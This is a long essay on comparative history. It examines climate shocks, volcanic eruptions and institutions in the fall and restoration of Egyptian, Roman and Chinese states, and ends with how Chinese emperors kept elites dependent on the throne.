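Many foreign rulers of Egypt took on the role of pharaoh. The Egyptian official Udjahorresnet recorded on his statue that he composed a pharaonic name for Cambyses and persuaded him to restore the temple of the goddess Neith at Sais. Darius I appears as a pharaoh on the walls of the temple at Hibis, making offerings to Egyptian gods. But the Persian kings lived far away and governed through a satrap, and Egyptians revolted several times. One revolt restored native kings, who ruled from 404 to 343 BCE, so pharaonic kingship could still help Egyptians regain independence more than a century after Cambyses.

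The Macedonian Ptolemies ruled from 305 BCE. They lived in Egypt, at Alexandria, and made much fuller use of the role of pharaoh. Assemblies of priests issued decrees praising them in theological terms, and the best known of these decrees is on the Rosetta Stone. Historians interpret the decrees as bargains in which a king gained religious sanction and an influential priesthood gained his favour. The king's enemies could use the same doctrine. The leaders of a great revolt at Thebes, which began in 207 BCE and lasted 20 years, had themselves crowned as pharaohs.

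Foreign rule broke the link between the pharaonic form of kingship and an independent Egypt. Under Rome, that form survived almost entirely in images. Sculptors still carved emperors as pharaohs on temple walls, while a prefect ran the country as a province and sent its grain abroad.

### Drought and the end of the Old Kingdom

Scholars have disputed for decades whether climate ended the Old Kingdom. Most of the Nile's summer flood comes from monsoon rain over Ethiopia, and several kinds of evidence indicate that this rain weakened around 2200 BCE. *Climate and drought lessons from ancient Egypt* (2012) reports that pollen and charcoal buried in the delta record a severe drought at about that time. In the Charles University abstracts, the archaeologist Harvey Weiss also cites evidence from cave deposits, marine cores and river sediments. He connects the "megadrought" with six changes, including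 the division of the state, the end of pyramid building and the abandonment of many settlements in the delta. But he concedes that nobody has yet quantified how far the flood fell or how much grain was lost.

The rival explanation starts with the provincial governors, whose offices became hereditary over the Sixth Dynasty and whose wealth grew as the king's declined. Tax exemptions deprived the treasury of land, and the destruction of the port of Byblos, in modern Lebanon, cut off a profitable royal trade. An uncertain succession after Pepi's long reign then gave the provinces a chance to assert themselves. Butzer estimates that such pressures had been building for at least 160 years. He wavers on the drought, writing in one passage that it is "possible but unproven" that Nile failures helped trigger the collapse, and in another that they "probably" caused a severe food crisis.

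Poor dating is the main obstacle to settling the matter. Johannes Jüngling and Julian Posch, also writing for the Charles University conference, point out that the reign lengths of most Sixth Dynasty kings are disputed. *Dynamics of Catastrophic Collapse and Recovery of Egyptian Civilization 2200-2000 BC* puts the exceptionally low floods at about 2150 BCE, about thirty years after Butzer's date for the collapse of royal authority. Other evidence suggests the drying started much earlier. Lake Turkana, which draws most of its water from the Ethiopian highlands, had stopped overflowing by about 2400 BCE, and the kingdom lasted another two centuries.

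The agricultural evidence is also mixed. Claire Malleson compared crop and weed remains from settlements between the delta and the southern frontier and found "remarkably little change" across the supposed drought, though she warns that excavators collected the samples in very different ways. Evidence is scarcest in the north, where a weak flood would do the most harm. Sarah Parcak, an archaeologist who thinks some of her colleagues resist environmental explanations, told National Geographic (2015) that the impact is hard to judge without good settlement data for the whole country.

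The two explanations may be compatible. Low floods would have hurt the delta and the royal capital at Memphis more than the south, shifting wealth towards the southern governors who were already gaining power.

The recovery is harder to explain by climate alone. Weiss dates the return of normal rainfall to about 1900 BCE, more than a century after Thebes reunited the country, and calls this early recovery a subject for further research. If his dates are right, Egyptians rebuilt the state during the drought blamed for its collapse. The Lake Turkana record, also only roughly dated, shows the rivers recovering from about 2000 BCE, closer to the reunification. The opposite happened at the end of the New Kingdom, when food prices fell rapidly between about 1100 and 1070 BCE but the kingdom continued to disintegrate.

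### Eruptions, floods and revolts under the Ptolemies

A single drought with uncertain dates can't show much about cause and effect. Volcanic eruptions are more useful because they recur and their timing doesn't depend on politics. A large eruption puts sulphurous gases into the stratosphere, where they form particles that reflect sunlight for a year or two. The cooling weakens the African monsoon, which reduces the Nile flood.

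Manning, Ludlow and colleagues (2017), in *Volcanic suppression of Nile summer flooding triggers revolt and constrains interstate conflict*, began by measuring how volcanic eruptions affected the Nile flood. They took eruption dates from sulphate in polar ice cores and flood heights from a gauge near Cairo, whose annual readings begin in 622 CE. In 61 eruption years, the flood averaged 22 cm lower than in 1,030 other years. For the most powerful eruptions, the shortfall was 61 cm. Descriptions of the flood in papyri, which cover 96 years of Ptolemaic rule, also suggest that floods were lower in eruption years, although only eight of those 96 years were eruption years.

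They then measured how many years separated political events from each eruption. The 260 years analysed included 16 eruption years and ten revolts with known starting dates. Three of the ten revolts began in an eruption year, and another five began within two years of one. By chance alone, about 0.6 revolts would be expected to begin in eruption years, and the probability of three or more doing so is around 2%.

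Three of the Ptolemies' nine wars against the Seleucid Empire, their rival in Syria and Mesopotamia, also ended in eruption years. The wars' start dates showed no such pattern, which makes sense if a failed flood mainly left kings without the means to keep fighting. Ptolemy III, for example, had marched as far as Babylon when he had to return in 245 BCE, two years after an eruption, to deal with a revolt at home. A later decree by his priests praises him for importing grain at great expense after the Nile had failed. Two of nine priestly decrees came in eruption years, and families sold more inherited land in several of the years after eruptions.

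There were only ten revolts, and Manning and colleagues tested each of four kinds of event at 17 time intervals from an eruption, so chance could produce a few results that were significant at the 5% level. Chance is a less likely explanation for the peak in revolts two years after eruptions, which was statistically significant at the 0.1% level. None of these revolts ended the dynasty. The Ptolemies lived through 18 eruption years in 276 years and lost Egypt to a Roman army, although two eruptions in the 40s BCE had brought famine and weakened Cleopatra's kingdom.

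### Eruptions and the fall of Chinese dynasties

China offers many more dynastic collapses to study. Gao, Ludlow and colleagues (2021), in *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes*, compared 156 eruptions with the fall of 68 dynasties, many of them regional, between 1 and 1911 CE. Because historians often disagree about when a dynasty fell, they surveyed 56 authorities and used the most common date. They looked for eruptions in a 13-year window, from ten years before each collapse to two years after it, to allow for dating errors in those last two years.

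Gao and colleagues found at least one eruption in the window for 62 of the 68 collapses. Eruptions in the list came every 12 years on average, so even if they had fallen at random, about 65% of the windows, or 44 of the 68, would contain one. To test the excess, the researchers scattered the collapse dates at random 10,000 times and counted the eruptions near them. The random dates matched the real average in only about 0.05% of trials. Shorter windows gave weaker results that were still significant at the 5% level.

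The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Chinese dynasties tended to fall in clusters during periods of division, when several small states coexisted. Min fell in 945 and the Later Jin in 946, so one eruption could precede both. Randomizing all 68 dates independently treats such pairs as separate evidence.

A second test used the number of wars each year from 850 to 1911 to measure existing stress. Among the 25 collapses in that period, those that followed heavier volcanic activity tended to come after fewer wars. The rank correlation was −0.41 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), the strongest of twenty results that each counted wars over a different number of years. In other years the correlation was close to zero. The Yuan dynasty fell in 1368 with no eruption in the window but after the most warfare of any case. The Ming fell in 1644 after heavy fighting and two eruptions.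 Gao and colleagues conclude that a small shock could bring down a dynasty already in trouble, and a large one could bring down even a fairly peaceful dynasty.

Yet some of the largest eruptions of the past two millennia, including Samalas in 1257 and Tambora in 1815, were not followed by the fall of a Chinese dynasty soon enough for the eruption to be a plausible cause.

### Do institutions decide the outcome?

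Butzer thinks environmental damage mostly contributed to crises that incompetence, corruption, civil war or invasion had started. His main evidence is the contrast between two breakdowns in Egypt, both of which probably involved failed Nile floods. The elites of the First Intermediate Period wanted the old order back and found leaders able to restore it. At the end of the New Kingdom, officials were corrupt and the priests who took power had no programme of recovery. Butzer's explanation is plausible, but two cases can't rule out others, such as the stronger foreign neighbours of the later period.

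In *Navigating polycrisis*, Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023) draw on the 169 crises in their Crisis Database to argue that judging how much damage a climatic shock does requires looking at every society it struck, including those that survived. Qing China shows how much the outcome can vary within one dynasty. In the eighteenth century, state granaries fed people through droughts and floods without major unrest. In the nineteenth century, similar droughts and floods hit a state with corrupt granaries, too little land and thousands of frustrated examination candidates, and rebellion spread. The Ottoman Empire survived what may have been its worst drought, in the 1590s, although parts of it lost half their people.

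Hoyer and colleagues risk circular reasoning when they infer from the Ottoman state's success in suppressing revolts that its cohesion stayed fairly high, because that success is part of what cohesion is supposed to explain. Their classification of cases is also open to challenge. They list the Tang dynasty, which fell in 907, as having collapsed without a major environmental stressor, but *Hydroclimatic instability accelerated the socio-political decline of the Tang Dynasty* finds that floods, drought and a shift from hardy millet to wheat and rice contributed. They count New Kingdom Egypt as a survivor of the climate shift that may have ended other Bronze Age states, but famine and inflation soon followed there, and the kingdom fell apart within about a century.

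The disagreement with the volcanic studies is smaller than it may seem. Francis Ludlow is a co-author of all three papers, and Manning and colleagues themselves call failed floods a "trigger" that acted on existing "primers" such as heavy taxes and ethnic tension.

### Trigger or cause

A shock is only a trigger if the order would have broken down soon anyway, and a cause in a stronger sense if the order would otherwise have lasted. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with heatwaves. Deaths dip after the peak if the heat killed only people who were about to die, but not if it killed people with years to live. Similarly, if eruptions only hastened the fall of doomed dynasties, unusually few should have fallen in the years after each cluster of collapses. If eruptions brought down dynasties that would otherwise have lasted, the total number of collapses should have risen.

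The Chinese data are poorly suited to this test because, with an eruption every 12 years, the aftermath of one overlaps with the next. A better approach would use tax receipts or grain reserves to measure each state's condition before a shock, then compare how states in different condition fared after the same shock. The war counts are a rough step in this direction. For the Old Kingdom, even the order of events is uncertain, so no one can yet say what part the drought played. The Ptolemaic evidence is consistent with climatic shocks triggering revolts, which the dynasty usually survived.

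Even when a shock destroyed a dynasty, the political order could survive. Under the Chinese doctrine of the mandate of heaven, a ruler who failed his people lost the right to rule, and a successful rebel could claim it. A famine could therefore discredit an emperor but leave the office intact for his successor. Gao and colleagues suggest that the doctrine made new dynasties easier to accept, and they found that warfare usually declined within about two years of a collapse.

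## Why China was reunified and Rome was not

Around 100 CE, the Roman and Han empires were about the same size. Rome ruled roughly 60 million people with an army of about 360,000, and a Han census in 2 CE had counted some 58 million people. Koyama (2021) points out in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* that both states governed through professional officials, paid standing armies out of taxes and were becoming more alike. Both then broke up. The Han fell in 220, and after a short reunification, peoples from the steppe frontier took northern China in the 310s. Rome's western court ended in 476. The Sui dynasty reunited China in 589, and later rulers reunited it after further divisions, but nobody ever rebuilt the western Roman Empire.

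China was unified for only part of its imperial history. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) cites a count in which one government ruled China for 1,142 of the 2,132 years from 221 BCE to 1911, or 54%. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) puts the total at 1,418 years, or 67%, presumably because its source counts dynasties that held less territory as unifying China. By either measure, China was far more unified than Europe. Fewer than 80 states ruled all or part of China between the first century and 1800, whereas Europe had 37 states in the year 600 alone and 114 in 1300.

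### How the western empire fell

Peter Heather and Bryan Ward-Perkins are the best-known recent defenders of the view that outsiders brought down the western empire. In Heather's account, Rome's military lead over its neighbours shrank while threats grew at several points along its long border. Persia became a much stronger rival in the third century and tied down a large part of the army in the east. The Huns then drove Goths across the Danube in 376, and other groups crossed the Rhine around 406. Ward-Perkins stresses the economic collapse that followed, when well-made pottery and tiled roofs became scarce across much of the west.

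Invasion did so much damage because taxes paid for the army. Each province that invaders occupied or plundered stopped paying, so the court could afford fewer soldiers and lost more provinces. The worst loss came in 439, when the Vandals captured Carthage and with it the grain and revenue of North Africa. In 468 the eastern emperor Leo I sent a large fleet to recover Africa, but it failed. Eight years later the court in Italy could not satisfy its own troops, who made Odoacer king. The loss of the tax base is therefore more an explanation of how the invasions did their damage than an alternative to them as a cause, although Roman civil wars also deprived the court of soldiers and revenue.

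The historian Kyle Harper gives nature a larger role in *The Fate of Rome* (2017). He argues that a warm, wet and stable climate favoured Rome's expansion, and that pandemics and a worsening climate later destroyed the empire. In their three-part review, *Plagues, climate change, and the end of an empire*, Haldon, Elton and colleagues agree that historians should consider the environment but dispute much of Harper's evidence. They write that he overlooked a major controversy about the second-century Antonine plague. They find his account of the sixth-century Justinianic Plague convincing as a story but built on rhetoric and "little evidence". They also call his approach deterministic because people's choices hardly figure in it.

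The dates also make disease a poor explanation for why the western government failed when it did. The Antonine plague began about three centuries before the western court fell, and the Justinianic Plague reached the Mediterranean 65 years after the fall, in 541. Disease may still have weakened the empire in the long run and made the west harder to recover.

### Why the eastern half survived

The eastern empire had the same laws, the same official religion and many of the same enemies, so any general decay of Roman institutions should have ruined it too. Its main advantage was the location of its wealth. Egypt, Syria and Asia Minor lay beyond the straits between Europe and Asia, and the Goths and Huns who ravaged the Balkans had no fleet to cross them. Constantinople had water on three sides and, from 413, a massive new wall on the fourth. The eastern court also fought few wars with Persia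 in the fifth century. It could therefore keep collecting taxes and paying its soldiers, and it could pay Attila not to attack when that was cheaper than fighting him.

In the seventh century the empire lost most of this advantage. Persians and Avars besieged Constantinople together in 626, and within two decades Arab armies had permanently taken Syria and Egypt. The remaining empire was much smaller and poorer, but its government still kept tax registers and paid officials. It survived by giving up territory it could not defend, so it was less stable in the thousand years after 476 than its long survival suggests.

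The eastern empire also made the most serious attempt to restore the western one. Justinian's generals conquered North Africa, Italy and part of Spain between 533 and the 550s. Constantinople lost most of Italy again within a generation but held North Africa until 698. Koyama's claim that the attempt "failed almost immediately" under invasion and plague is therefore too harsh for Africa.

Rome's first conquest of the Mediterranean depended on conditions that Justinian could not reproduce. Koyama estimates that in 225 BCE the Roman Republic had 160,000 men under arms out of about 3 million people, or 5.3%, when settled farming societies seldom managed 1%. Rome also had only one serious naval rival, Carthage. The historian Walter Scheidel concludes in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that no power ever again held the entire Mediterranean coast for long.

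### The fractured-land model

Jared Diamond argued in the 1990s that mountains, forests and an indented coastline divided Europe, while China had a large and open heartland. Critics replied that China is more mountainous than Europe. More than 33% of China proper, the farmland south of the Great Wall and east of Tibet, lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues answer that the location of the mountains matters more than their area. China's are mostly in the south and west and do not divide the northern plain, but the Alps and Pyrenees cut Italy and Spain off from France.

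They tested the idea with a simulation. It divides the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each 28 km in radius, or about a day's walk, and each hexagon begins in 1000 BCE as an independent state. The simulation then runs for 500 rounds of five years, to 1500 CE. In each round a hexagon may come into conflict with a neighbour, and fertile land attracts more conflict. If the two belong to different states, i and j, the chance that state i wins is

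P(i wins) = [Y_i / (Y_i + Y_j)] × [1 / (1 + d)]

where Y is the total farm productivity of everything a state holds and d measures how difficult the terrain and climate are in the harder of the two hexagons. The winner takes only the contested hexagon. On easy ground, where d is 0, a state with twice its enemy's resources wins two times in three. In very rugged country, where d is 2, it wins 22% of the time, loses 11% and otherwise fights to a stalemate. Border hexagons can also secede, and they do so more often when they are rugged and when their state has a long frontier.

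Each conquest makes the next one easier because it raises the state's Y for the next war. Unity is the sum of the squares of each state's share of a region's hexagons, so one state holding everything scores 1 and five equal states score 0.2. Each version of the simulation was run 30 times.

| Obstacles to conquest | Farmland | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | China close to 1 by 1500, Europe about 0.2 |
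| None | Real | China unites first, Europe a few centuries later |
| Real | Uniform | Almost the same as with real farmland |
| None | Uniform | China and Europe unite at a similar pace |

Either the obstacles or the distribution of good farmland is therefore enough to put China ahead. The result held when the researchers changed the crop data and the rules for starting wars. The version most relevant to restoration adds random political crises and begins with the actual map of 250 CE, when Rome was still united and China had split into the Three Kingdoms. If the simulated Rome collapsed, it never reunified, whereas China consolidated again after every collapse.

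This is less of an independent test than it seems, because the model can hardly produce a Roman Empire in the first place. Neither raising farm yields around the Mediterranean nor giving Rome a military advantage created one. The two changes together produced larger empires, but these seldom crossed the Alps. A model that makes a Roman Empire so unlikely will also predict that one won't return. The timing for China is also loose, because China's score passes 0.5 only around 500 CE, some seven centuries after the Qin conquest. The researchers reply that the Qin and Han did not control much of the south.

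Their model also leaves out alliances, but they expect adding them would strengthen the result. In Europe, several states of similar strength could combine against Louis XIV or Napoleon. In third-century China, Wu and Shu allied against Wei, which held the northern plain, but they lost once the north could use its full resources against them.

The fractured-land simulation treats the sea as a barrier, making wars across water a tenth as likely as wars on land and letting a state bring only a third of its overseas resources to a fight. But ships made the Mediterranean easy to cross. *Networks and the Resilience and Fall of Empires* (2018) compares transport networks in the two empires by removing every link that took more than a day to travel. A large connected part of the Mediterranean network survived, while the Chinese one broke into fragments of at most 20 places. China may therefore have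 been harder to hold together than the Roman Empire. This is compatible with the simulation's result if the northern plain made China easier to conquer but not easier to govern.

The effect of China's mountains also varied. *Topological Signatures of Imperial Collapse and Fragmentation* (2026), a network model of the Han Empire, matches the Three Kingdoms to regions separated by mountain ranges, yet describes the same barriers as "present but not decisive" under united rule. Geography helps explain where China split, but is less useful for explaining when.

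### One dangerous frontier or several

Scheidel attributes much of China's unity to the Eurasian steppe, the belt of grassland that runs from Mongolia to Hungary. Mounted herders could raid farming states and retreat where infantry could not follow. China was far more exposed to them than western Europe. Even Guangzhou, on China's south coast, is almost as close to the steppe as Vienna. Distance protected Europe because nomad armies needed pasture. According to Koyama, the Mongols needed about ten horses per man, more than central or western Europe could feed.

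Ko and colleagues add that the direction of a threat matters as well as its size. They model a continent as a line with an enemy at one end or both. An army's strength falls from M at the capital to M − βt² at distance t, where β reflects how hard it is to move troops and supplies.

Suppose a continent's only enemy is at one end and is very strong. If two states share the continent, the exposed one must pay for almost the whole defence out of half the revenue and may go bankrupt, while a single empire would have twice the income to pay for the same army. If there are weaker enemies at both ends, a central capital is half a continent from each frontier, while two states can each keep an army close to one. Halving the distance cuts the loss of strength to a quarter, so division is cheaper when β, the rate at which armies lose strength with distance, is large, as it was before modern transport.

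The locations of capital cities fit this argument well. For 1,187 of the 1,418 years that China was united, its capital was Chang'an or Beijing, both near the northern frontier and far from the richest farmland. Roman emperors likewise moved from Rome to cities nearer the fighting, and Constantine chose Constantinople partly because it was within reach of both the Danube and the eastern frontier.

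The statistical evidence is weaker. Across 203 decades of Chinese history, Ko and colleagues found that each additional nomad attack in a decade lowered the chance that China was united in that decade by 1.2 percentage points and raised it in the next decade by 2.0 points. Because unity tended to persist, they calculate that a lasting increase of one attack per decade would eventually raise the chance of unity by 6.3 points. But that figure is about eight times the 0.8-point difference between the two estimates, which are both imprecise. Their test rules out the possibility that both effects are zero, but the effects could still cancel out, which would leave no long-run effect.

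Ko and colleagues' main European example is the empire of Charlemagne, which Vikings, Magyars and Muslims attacked from three directions in the ninth and tenth centuries. The order of events fits their argument poorly, because Charlemagne's grandsons divided the empire in 843 after a civil war, more than half a century before the main Magyar invasions. They also acknowledge that the number of European states kept rising after 1100, when outside threats had eased. They suggest that the earlier division had by then allowed independent cities and a powerful Church to become established.

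### Taxes, officials and the Mandate of Heaven

The Mandate of Heaven helps explain why a conqueror of China would rebuild the old order rather than set up a different one, which neither plains nor nomads explain. It let a rebel condemn the emperor and still claim his office. The Zhou kings first used the idea in the eleventh century BCE to justify overthrowing the Shang, and later Confucian thinkers, above all Mencius, taught that a ruler kept the mandate by protecting the people and taxing them moderately. Since there was only one mandate, the ruler of half of China was in theory either a usurper or an emperor who had yet to conquer the rest.

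In practice, the doctrine did not force anyone to reunite the country. Rival emperors claimed the mandate for most of the period from 317 to 589. In 1005 the Song dynasty made a treaty with its northern neighbour, the Liao, in which each recognized the other's ruler as an emperor, and the peace lasted more than a century.

Western Europe also kept its imperial ideal, but the prestige of the imperial title was evidently not enough to restore an empire. The pope crowned Charlemagne emperor in 800, and German kings used the title of Roman emperor until 1806, though by the thirteenth century their empire was a loose federation of principalities.

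The two regions differed more in the administration a conqueror found. The steppe peoples who ruled northern China after 317 employed Chinese officials with a Confucian education, who knew how to register households and collect grain and cloth. In 485 one of their dynasties, the Northern Wei, began allotting land to farming families and taxing them on it, and the Sui and Tang took over the system. Koyama, citing the historian Chris Wickham, reports that the Roman land tax gradually disappeared in the west. Kings there rewarded their soldiers with estates instead of pay, so they no longer needed the tax, but they had to bargain with landed warriors who had their own followers. When Charlemagne conquered much of the old western empire, he was unable to tax it as a Roman emperor had.

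This explanation has an advantage over the others because it can be tested on Rome itself. The eastern and western halves shared a religion and an imperial tradition, but the eastern half kept its tax system and remained an empire. The explanation does not account for why the conquerors of northern China maintained the registers when the kings of Gaul let them lapse. The need for revenue may be part of the reason, since rulers in northern China still had to pay an army to fight steppe cavalry.

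The common script is a weaker explanation. The Qin standardized Chinese characters, so literate people everywhere could read an order from the capital, whatever form of Chinese they spoke. But educated people across western Europe could read Latin for more than a thousand years after 476, and this did not unite them politically. An alphabet did make local languages easier to write, which may have hardened existing divisions.

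Many historians also credit the Catholic Church with keeping Europe divided, because popes could excommunicate kings and support one ruler against another. In Scheidel's view, the popes' independence was mostly a result of that division. Byzantine and Russian rulers kept their churches under much closer control, so Christianity was compatible with empire where the state was strong. Once popes were independent, though, they had a strong reason to prevent a new emperor from taking that independence away.

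### Evidence from other regions

China and Rome differed in so many ways that almost any contrast between them can pass for a cause, so explanations that also make predictions about other regions deserve more confidence. The fractured-land model makes such predictions with some success. In its simulations, a dominant state often arises in northern India but does not conquer the whole subcontinent, and Southeast Asia stays more divided than Europe. Both results match the historical record. The model did badly at first in Africa and the Americas, for example by placing large empires in Argentina and the eastern United States. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues improved the fit by allowing for tropical disease, the slow spread of maize and the use of guano as fertilizer in Peru. These changes are reasonable, but the team made them after seeing the errors.

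The steppe argument also has support beyond China. In 2013, the historian Peter Turchin and colleagues simulated 3,000 years of warfare across Africa and Eurasia, with military technology spreading outward from the steppe. *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019) reports that their model accounts for 65% of the variance in the historical data, and that horse warfare and distance from the steppe are the best single predictors. Ko and colleagues also point to maps showing considerable political consolidation in central and eastern Europe between the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries as the Ottomans advanced, which would be expected when a threat comes from one side.

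Egypt's kings repeatedly reunited their country without a steppe frontier, so such a frontier was not necessary for reunification. Egypt and China both had a compact, productive core and clerks who could still collect taxes when a new ruler took over. The evidence for those two causes is the strongest. The script argument and the claim that an independent Church kept an empire from returning rest only on the contrast between China and Europe.

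Geography and the steppe cannot by themselves explain why China's periods of division became much shorter, especially after 1300, because neither changed much between the Han and the Qing. Ko and colleagues report that Chinese historians often attribute the change to stronger institutions, above all the examinations for office, which broke the power of the great local families.

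## Keeping elites dependent on the ruler: imperial China

Chinese emperors needed capable officials and generals to govern, but these were also the people best placed to remove them. Chen and Lin (2026), in *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China*, examined 1,948 rulers of 448 states in what is now China between 1046 BCE and 1911 CE and found that 35.7% died unnaturally. Peasant uprisings accounted for only 1.4% of the killings, or about ten. Relatives, trusted ministers and invading armies carried out the rest.

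One solution was to kill dangerous subordinates once the ruler no longer needed them. *Determinants of political purges in autocracies* finds that founding emperors were more likely to execute commanders, especially those who were already prominent before the dynasty began. Purges became more frequent towards the end of a founder's life, which suggests founders feared for their heirs. But purges also removed the heir's defenders. The Hongwu emperor, who founded the Ming in 1368, executed tens of thousands of people, including many of his best generals. After he died in 1398, his young grandson had few experienced commanders left, and an uncle with his own army took the throne in 1402.

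Over about a thousand years, Chinese governments also developed institutions that made an official's career depend on the throne.

### Examinations, postings and inspection

The Sui dynasty began choosing some officials by written examination around 600, and the system lasted, with interruptions, until the Qing abolished it in 1905. Under the Ming and Qing, a candidate first had to qualify in his home county and prefecture. He could then take the provincial examination, normally held every three years, and after that the metropolitan examination in the capital. A final palace examination ranked the successful candidates in the emperor's name. Most questions were about the Confucian classics, and most candidates never got past the early stages.

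The Song dynasty made two changes that tied graduates more closely to the emperor. In 973 its founder introduced a regular palace examination, so that new officials would see him, rather than an examiner, as their patron. By the early eleventh century, clerks were covering the candidates' names and copying their papers, so that examiners could not recognize a friend's handwriting.

Sons could not inherit a degree, so a family that wanted to keep its position needed new graduates in each generation, although sons of high officials could still enter government by privilege, particularly under the Song. *Why China Succeeds* (2026) argues that a hereditary aristocracy would have left the most capable and potentially disruptive people outside the government, where they would have caused unrest. But the examinations also made enemies of some men who failed them. According to traditional accounts,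 one was Huang Chao, whose rebellion ruined the Tang. Another was Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64.

In *A Theory of Power Structure and Institutional Compatibility*, Jia, Roland and Xie (2021) offer a model in which a ruler with stronger absolute power gains more from making elites and commoners more equal in power and rights. They use it to explain why imperial China had a stronger ruler than premodern Europe but a smaller gap between elites and commoners.

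Once a graduate had a post, other rules kept him from building a local following. The "rule of avoidance" barred him from serving in his home province, and the Qing extended the ban to anywhere within 500 *li* (somewhat under 300 km) of his home. Officials normally moved on after about three years. A county magistrate therefore had no relatives or land in his district and often didn't speak the local dialect. The Tokugawa shoguns of Japan left lords in charge of their own lands, so they had to hold the lords' families hostage instead.

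The censorate, a separate branch of government, watched the other officials. Under the Ming it had about 110 investigating censors, who toured the provinces and could take charges against much more senior officials directly to the emperor. Censors could also criticize the emperor himself, but the Qing restricted this and relied more on secret reports that officials sent to the throne.

These rules had a serious drawback, because an outsider on a short posting knew little about the place he governed. Around 1800 the average magistrate was responsible for more than 200,000 people. He depended on local clerks and on the gentry, the families of degree holders who lived in the county permanently. *Why China Succeeds* notes that imperial authority rarely reached below the county, which made the gentry the natural leaders of rural society. The avoidance rule stopped officials from becoming local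 lords, but it left much of the power in the countryside with people the emperor had not appointed.

### From aristocrats to graduates

The examinations did little at first to weaken the old aristocracy. Under the Tang, the state kept an official list of great clans, and Wang (2019) writes in *China's State Development in Comparative Historical Perspective* that emperors recruited officials almost exclusively from it. Men from these clans could inherit their fathers' positions. The clans numbered a few hundred at most, and their leading families lived in the two capitals, Chang'an and Luoyang, and married one another. Only 20 or 30 men a year earned the highest examination degree, and many of them came from the same clans.

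Huang Chao's rebels destroyed this elite between 874 and 884, capturing both capitals and killing most of the aristocracy. When the Song reunited most of the country in the following century, their emperors replaced the aristocrats by expanding the examinations, which soon produced about 200 graduates a year at the highest level.

The new officials came from gentry families across the country. A candidate needed a recommendation from the gentry of his district to sit the first examination, so families benefited from marrying into rich or influential households nearby. According to Wang in the Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power*, officials in the capital therefore had strong ties to their neighbours at home but few to each other.

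### The sovereign's dilemma

In *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* (2022), the political scientist Yuhua Wang argues that this change made emperors safer and the state weaker. An elite united enough to strengthen the state can also remove the ruler. A ruler who divides the elite is safer but loses the support he needs to raise taxes and build an army. Wang calls this trade-off the "sovereign's dilemma".

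In this argument, elites can protect their relatives and property either by paying taxes for state protection or by organizing their own through kinship groups and private guards. The cost of private protection rises in proportion to the area covered, while the state can protect an extra district at little extra cost. Suppose private guards cost a family 10 units a year per district, and its share of the tax for a national army is 30. If all its relatives live in one district, the family saves 20 by hiring guards and opposing the tax. If they live in five districts, guards cost 50, so the family does better with a strong state.

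Wang supports this with maps of where the relatives of major officials lived. In the late Tang, blood and marriage tied families across distant parts of the empire, but in the early Song these ties were mostly local. The probability that elites would depose an emperor, measured as a 100-year moving average, rose to almost 50% in the late Tang and fell from the Song onwards. Taxes also fell, from more than 15% of the economy in the early Song to about 1% under the Qing.

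He also uses a failed reform to illustrate the dilemma. In 1065 defence took more than 80% of the Song state's income, and the government ran its first overall deficit. Four years later the emperor Shenzong and his minister Wang Anshi began a programme to survey the land, tax estates that the rich had hidden and replace private forces with a national army. Local officials delayed it and rivals at court attacked it. Shenzong kept some of those rivals in office, following a minister's advice that it was important "to have people of different opinions stirring each other up". Wang Anshi resigned in 1074, after critics blamed a drought on his policies, and opponents abolished the reforms after Shenzong died in 1085. In 1127 the Jurchen, a people from the northeast, drove the dynasty out of northern China.

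The website *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World* has calculated averages for each period from Wang's published data:

| Period | Rulers | Average reign, years | Deposed by elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | 23 | 13.8 | 30% |
| Northern Song | 20 | 23.2 | 0% |
| Southern Song | 24 | 17.2 | 21% |
| Yuan | 9 | 8.9 | 22% |
| Ming | 18 | 18.2 | 0% |
| Qing | 9 | 28.7 | 11% |

The figures broadly fit Wang's account but should be read with care. Each half of the Song had only nine emperors, so the counts of 20 and 24 must include rulers of neighbouring states. The zero for the Ming leaves out the emperor whose uncle overthrew him in 1402 and another whom generals and eunuchs deposed in 1457. Adding those two would give the Ming the same rate as the Qing. The Qing figure counts a single ruler, presumably the Guangxu emperor, whom the dowager empress Cixi confined to the palace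 in 1898.

### Problems with the dilemma

Wang counts five of twelve late Tang emperors as toppled by coups. These coups are weak evidence that a national marriage network made rulers unsafe, because aristocrats did not lead the best-known ones. Palace eunuchs, who commanded the capital's army, forced Shunzong to abdicate in 805, probably murdered Xianzong in 820 and murdered Jingzong in 826. Zhu Wen, a former follower of Huang Chao, had Zhaozong killed in 904 and took the throne from the last Tang emperor in 907, after most of the great clans had gone. The aristocracy may still have limited emperors' power in other ways.

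The dates of the tax decline don't fit neatly either. Wang puts the peak of China's fiscal capacity in the eleventh century. In 1086, China's revenue as a share of the economy was more than ten times England's. By then the aristocracy had been gone for two centuries, and Wang's maps show that elite families had become local. A delay of several generations could explain this. Many historians date the elite's turn towards local marriages and projects to the years after 1127, which would fit the tax figures better.

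Emperors also chose to keep taxes low. The Hongwu emperor set modest land-tax quotas that his successors seldom raised, and the Kangxi emperor froze the head-tax quota in 1712. Both were among the most powerful rulers in Chinese history, so resistance from local elites can't fully explain the low taxes. Confucian teaching praised light taxation, and a dynasty that feared peasant revolts had its own reasons to follow that teaching.

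Wang makes a better case against the theory that war builds strong states. Between 1000 and 1799, China had 1,470 recorded land conflicts and Europe had about 850. China's external wars peaked in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, after its government had already begun to weaken its fiscal policies. War alone evidently did not make Chinese elites willing to pay for a stronger state.

Marriage and inheritance customs may also help explain why emperors were secure. Wang's earlier study of more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe, *Sons and Lovers* (2018), found that these customs strongly affected rulers' survival. Chinese emperors could take concubines, and according to *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* they had 6.97 sons on average. An emperor was therefore much less likely than a European king to die without a male heir. This may explain some of the difference between the two regions,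 but emperors had concubines long before the Song, so it can't easily explain why depositions became rarer afterwards.

### Huang on stability and stagnation

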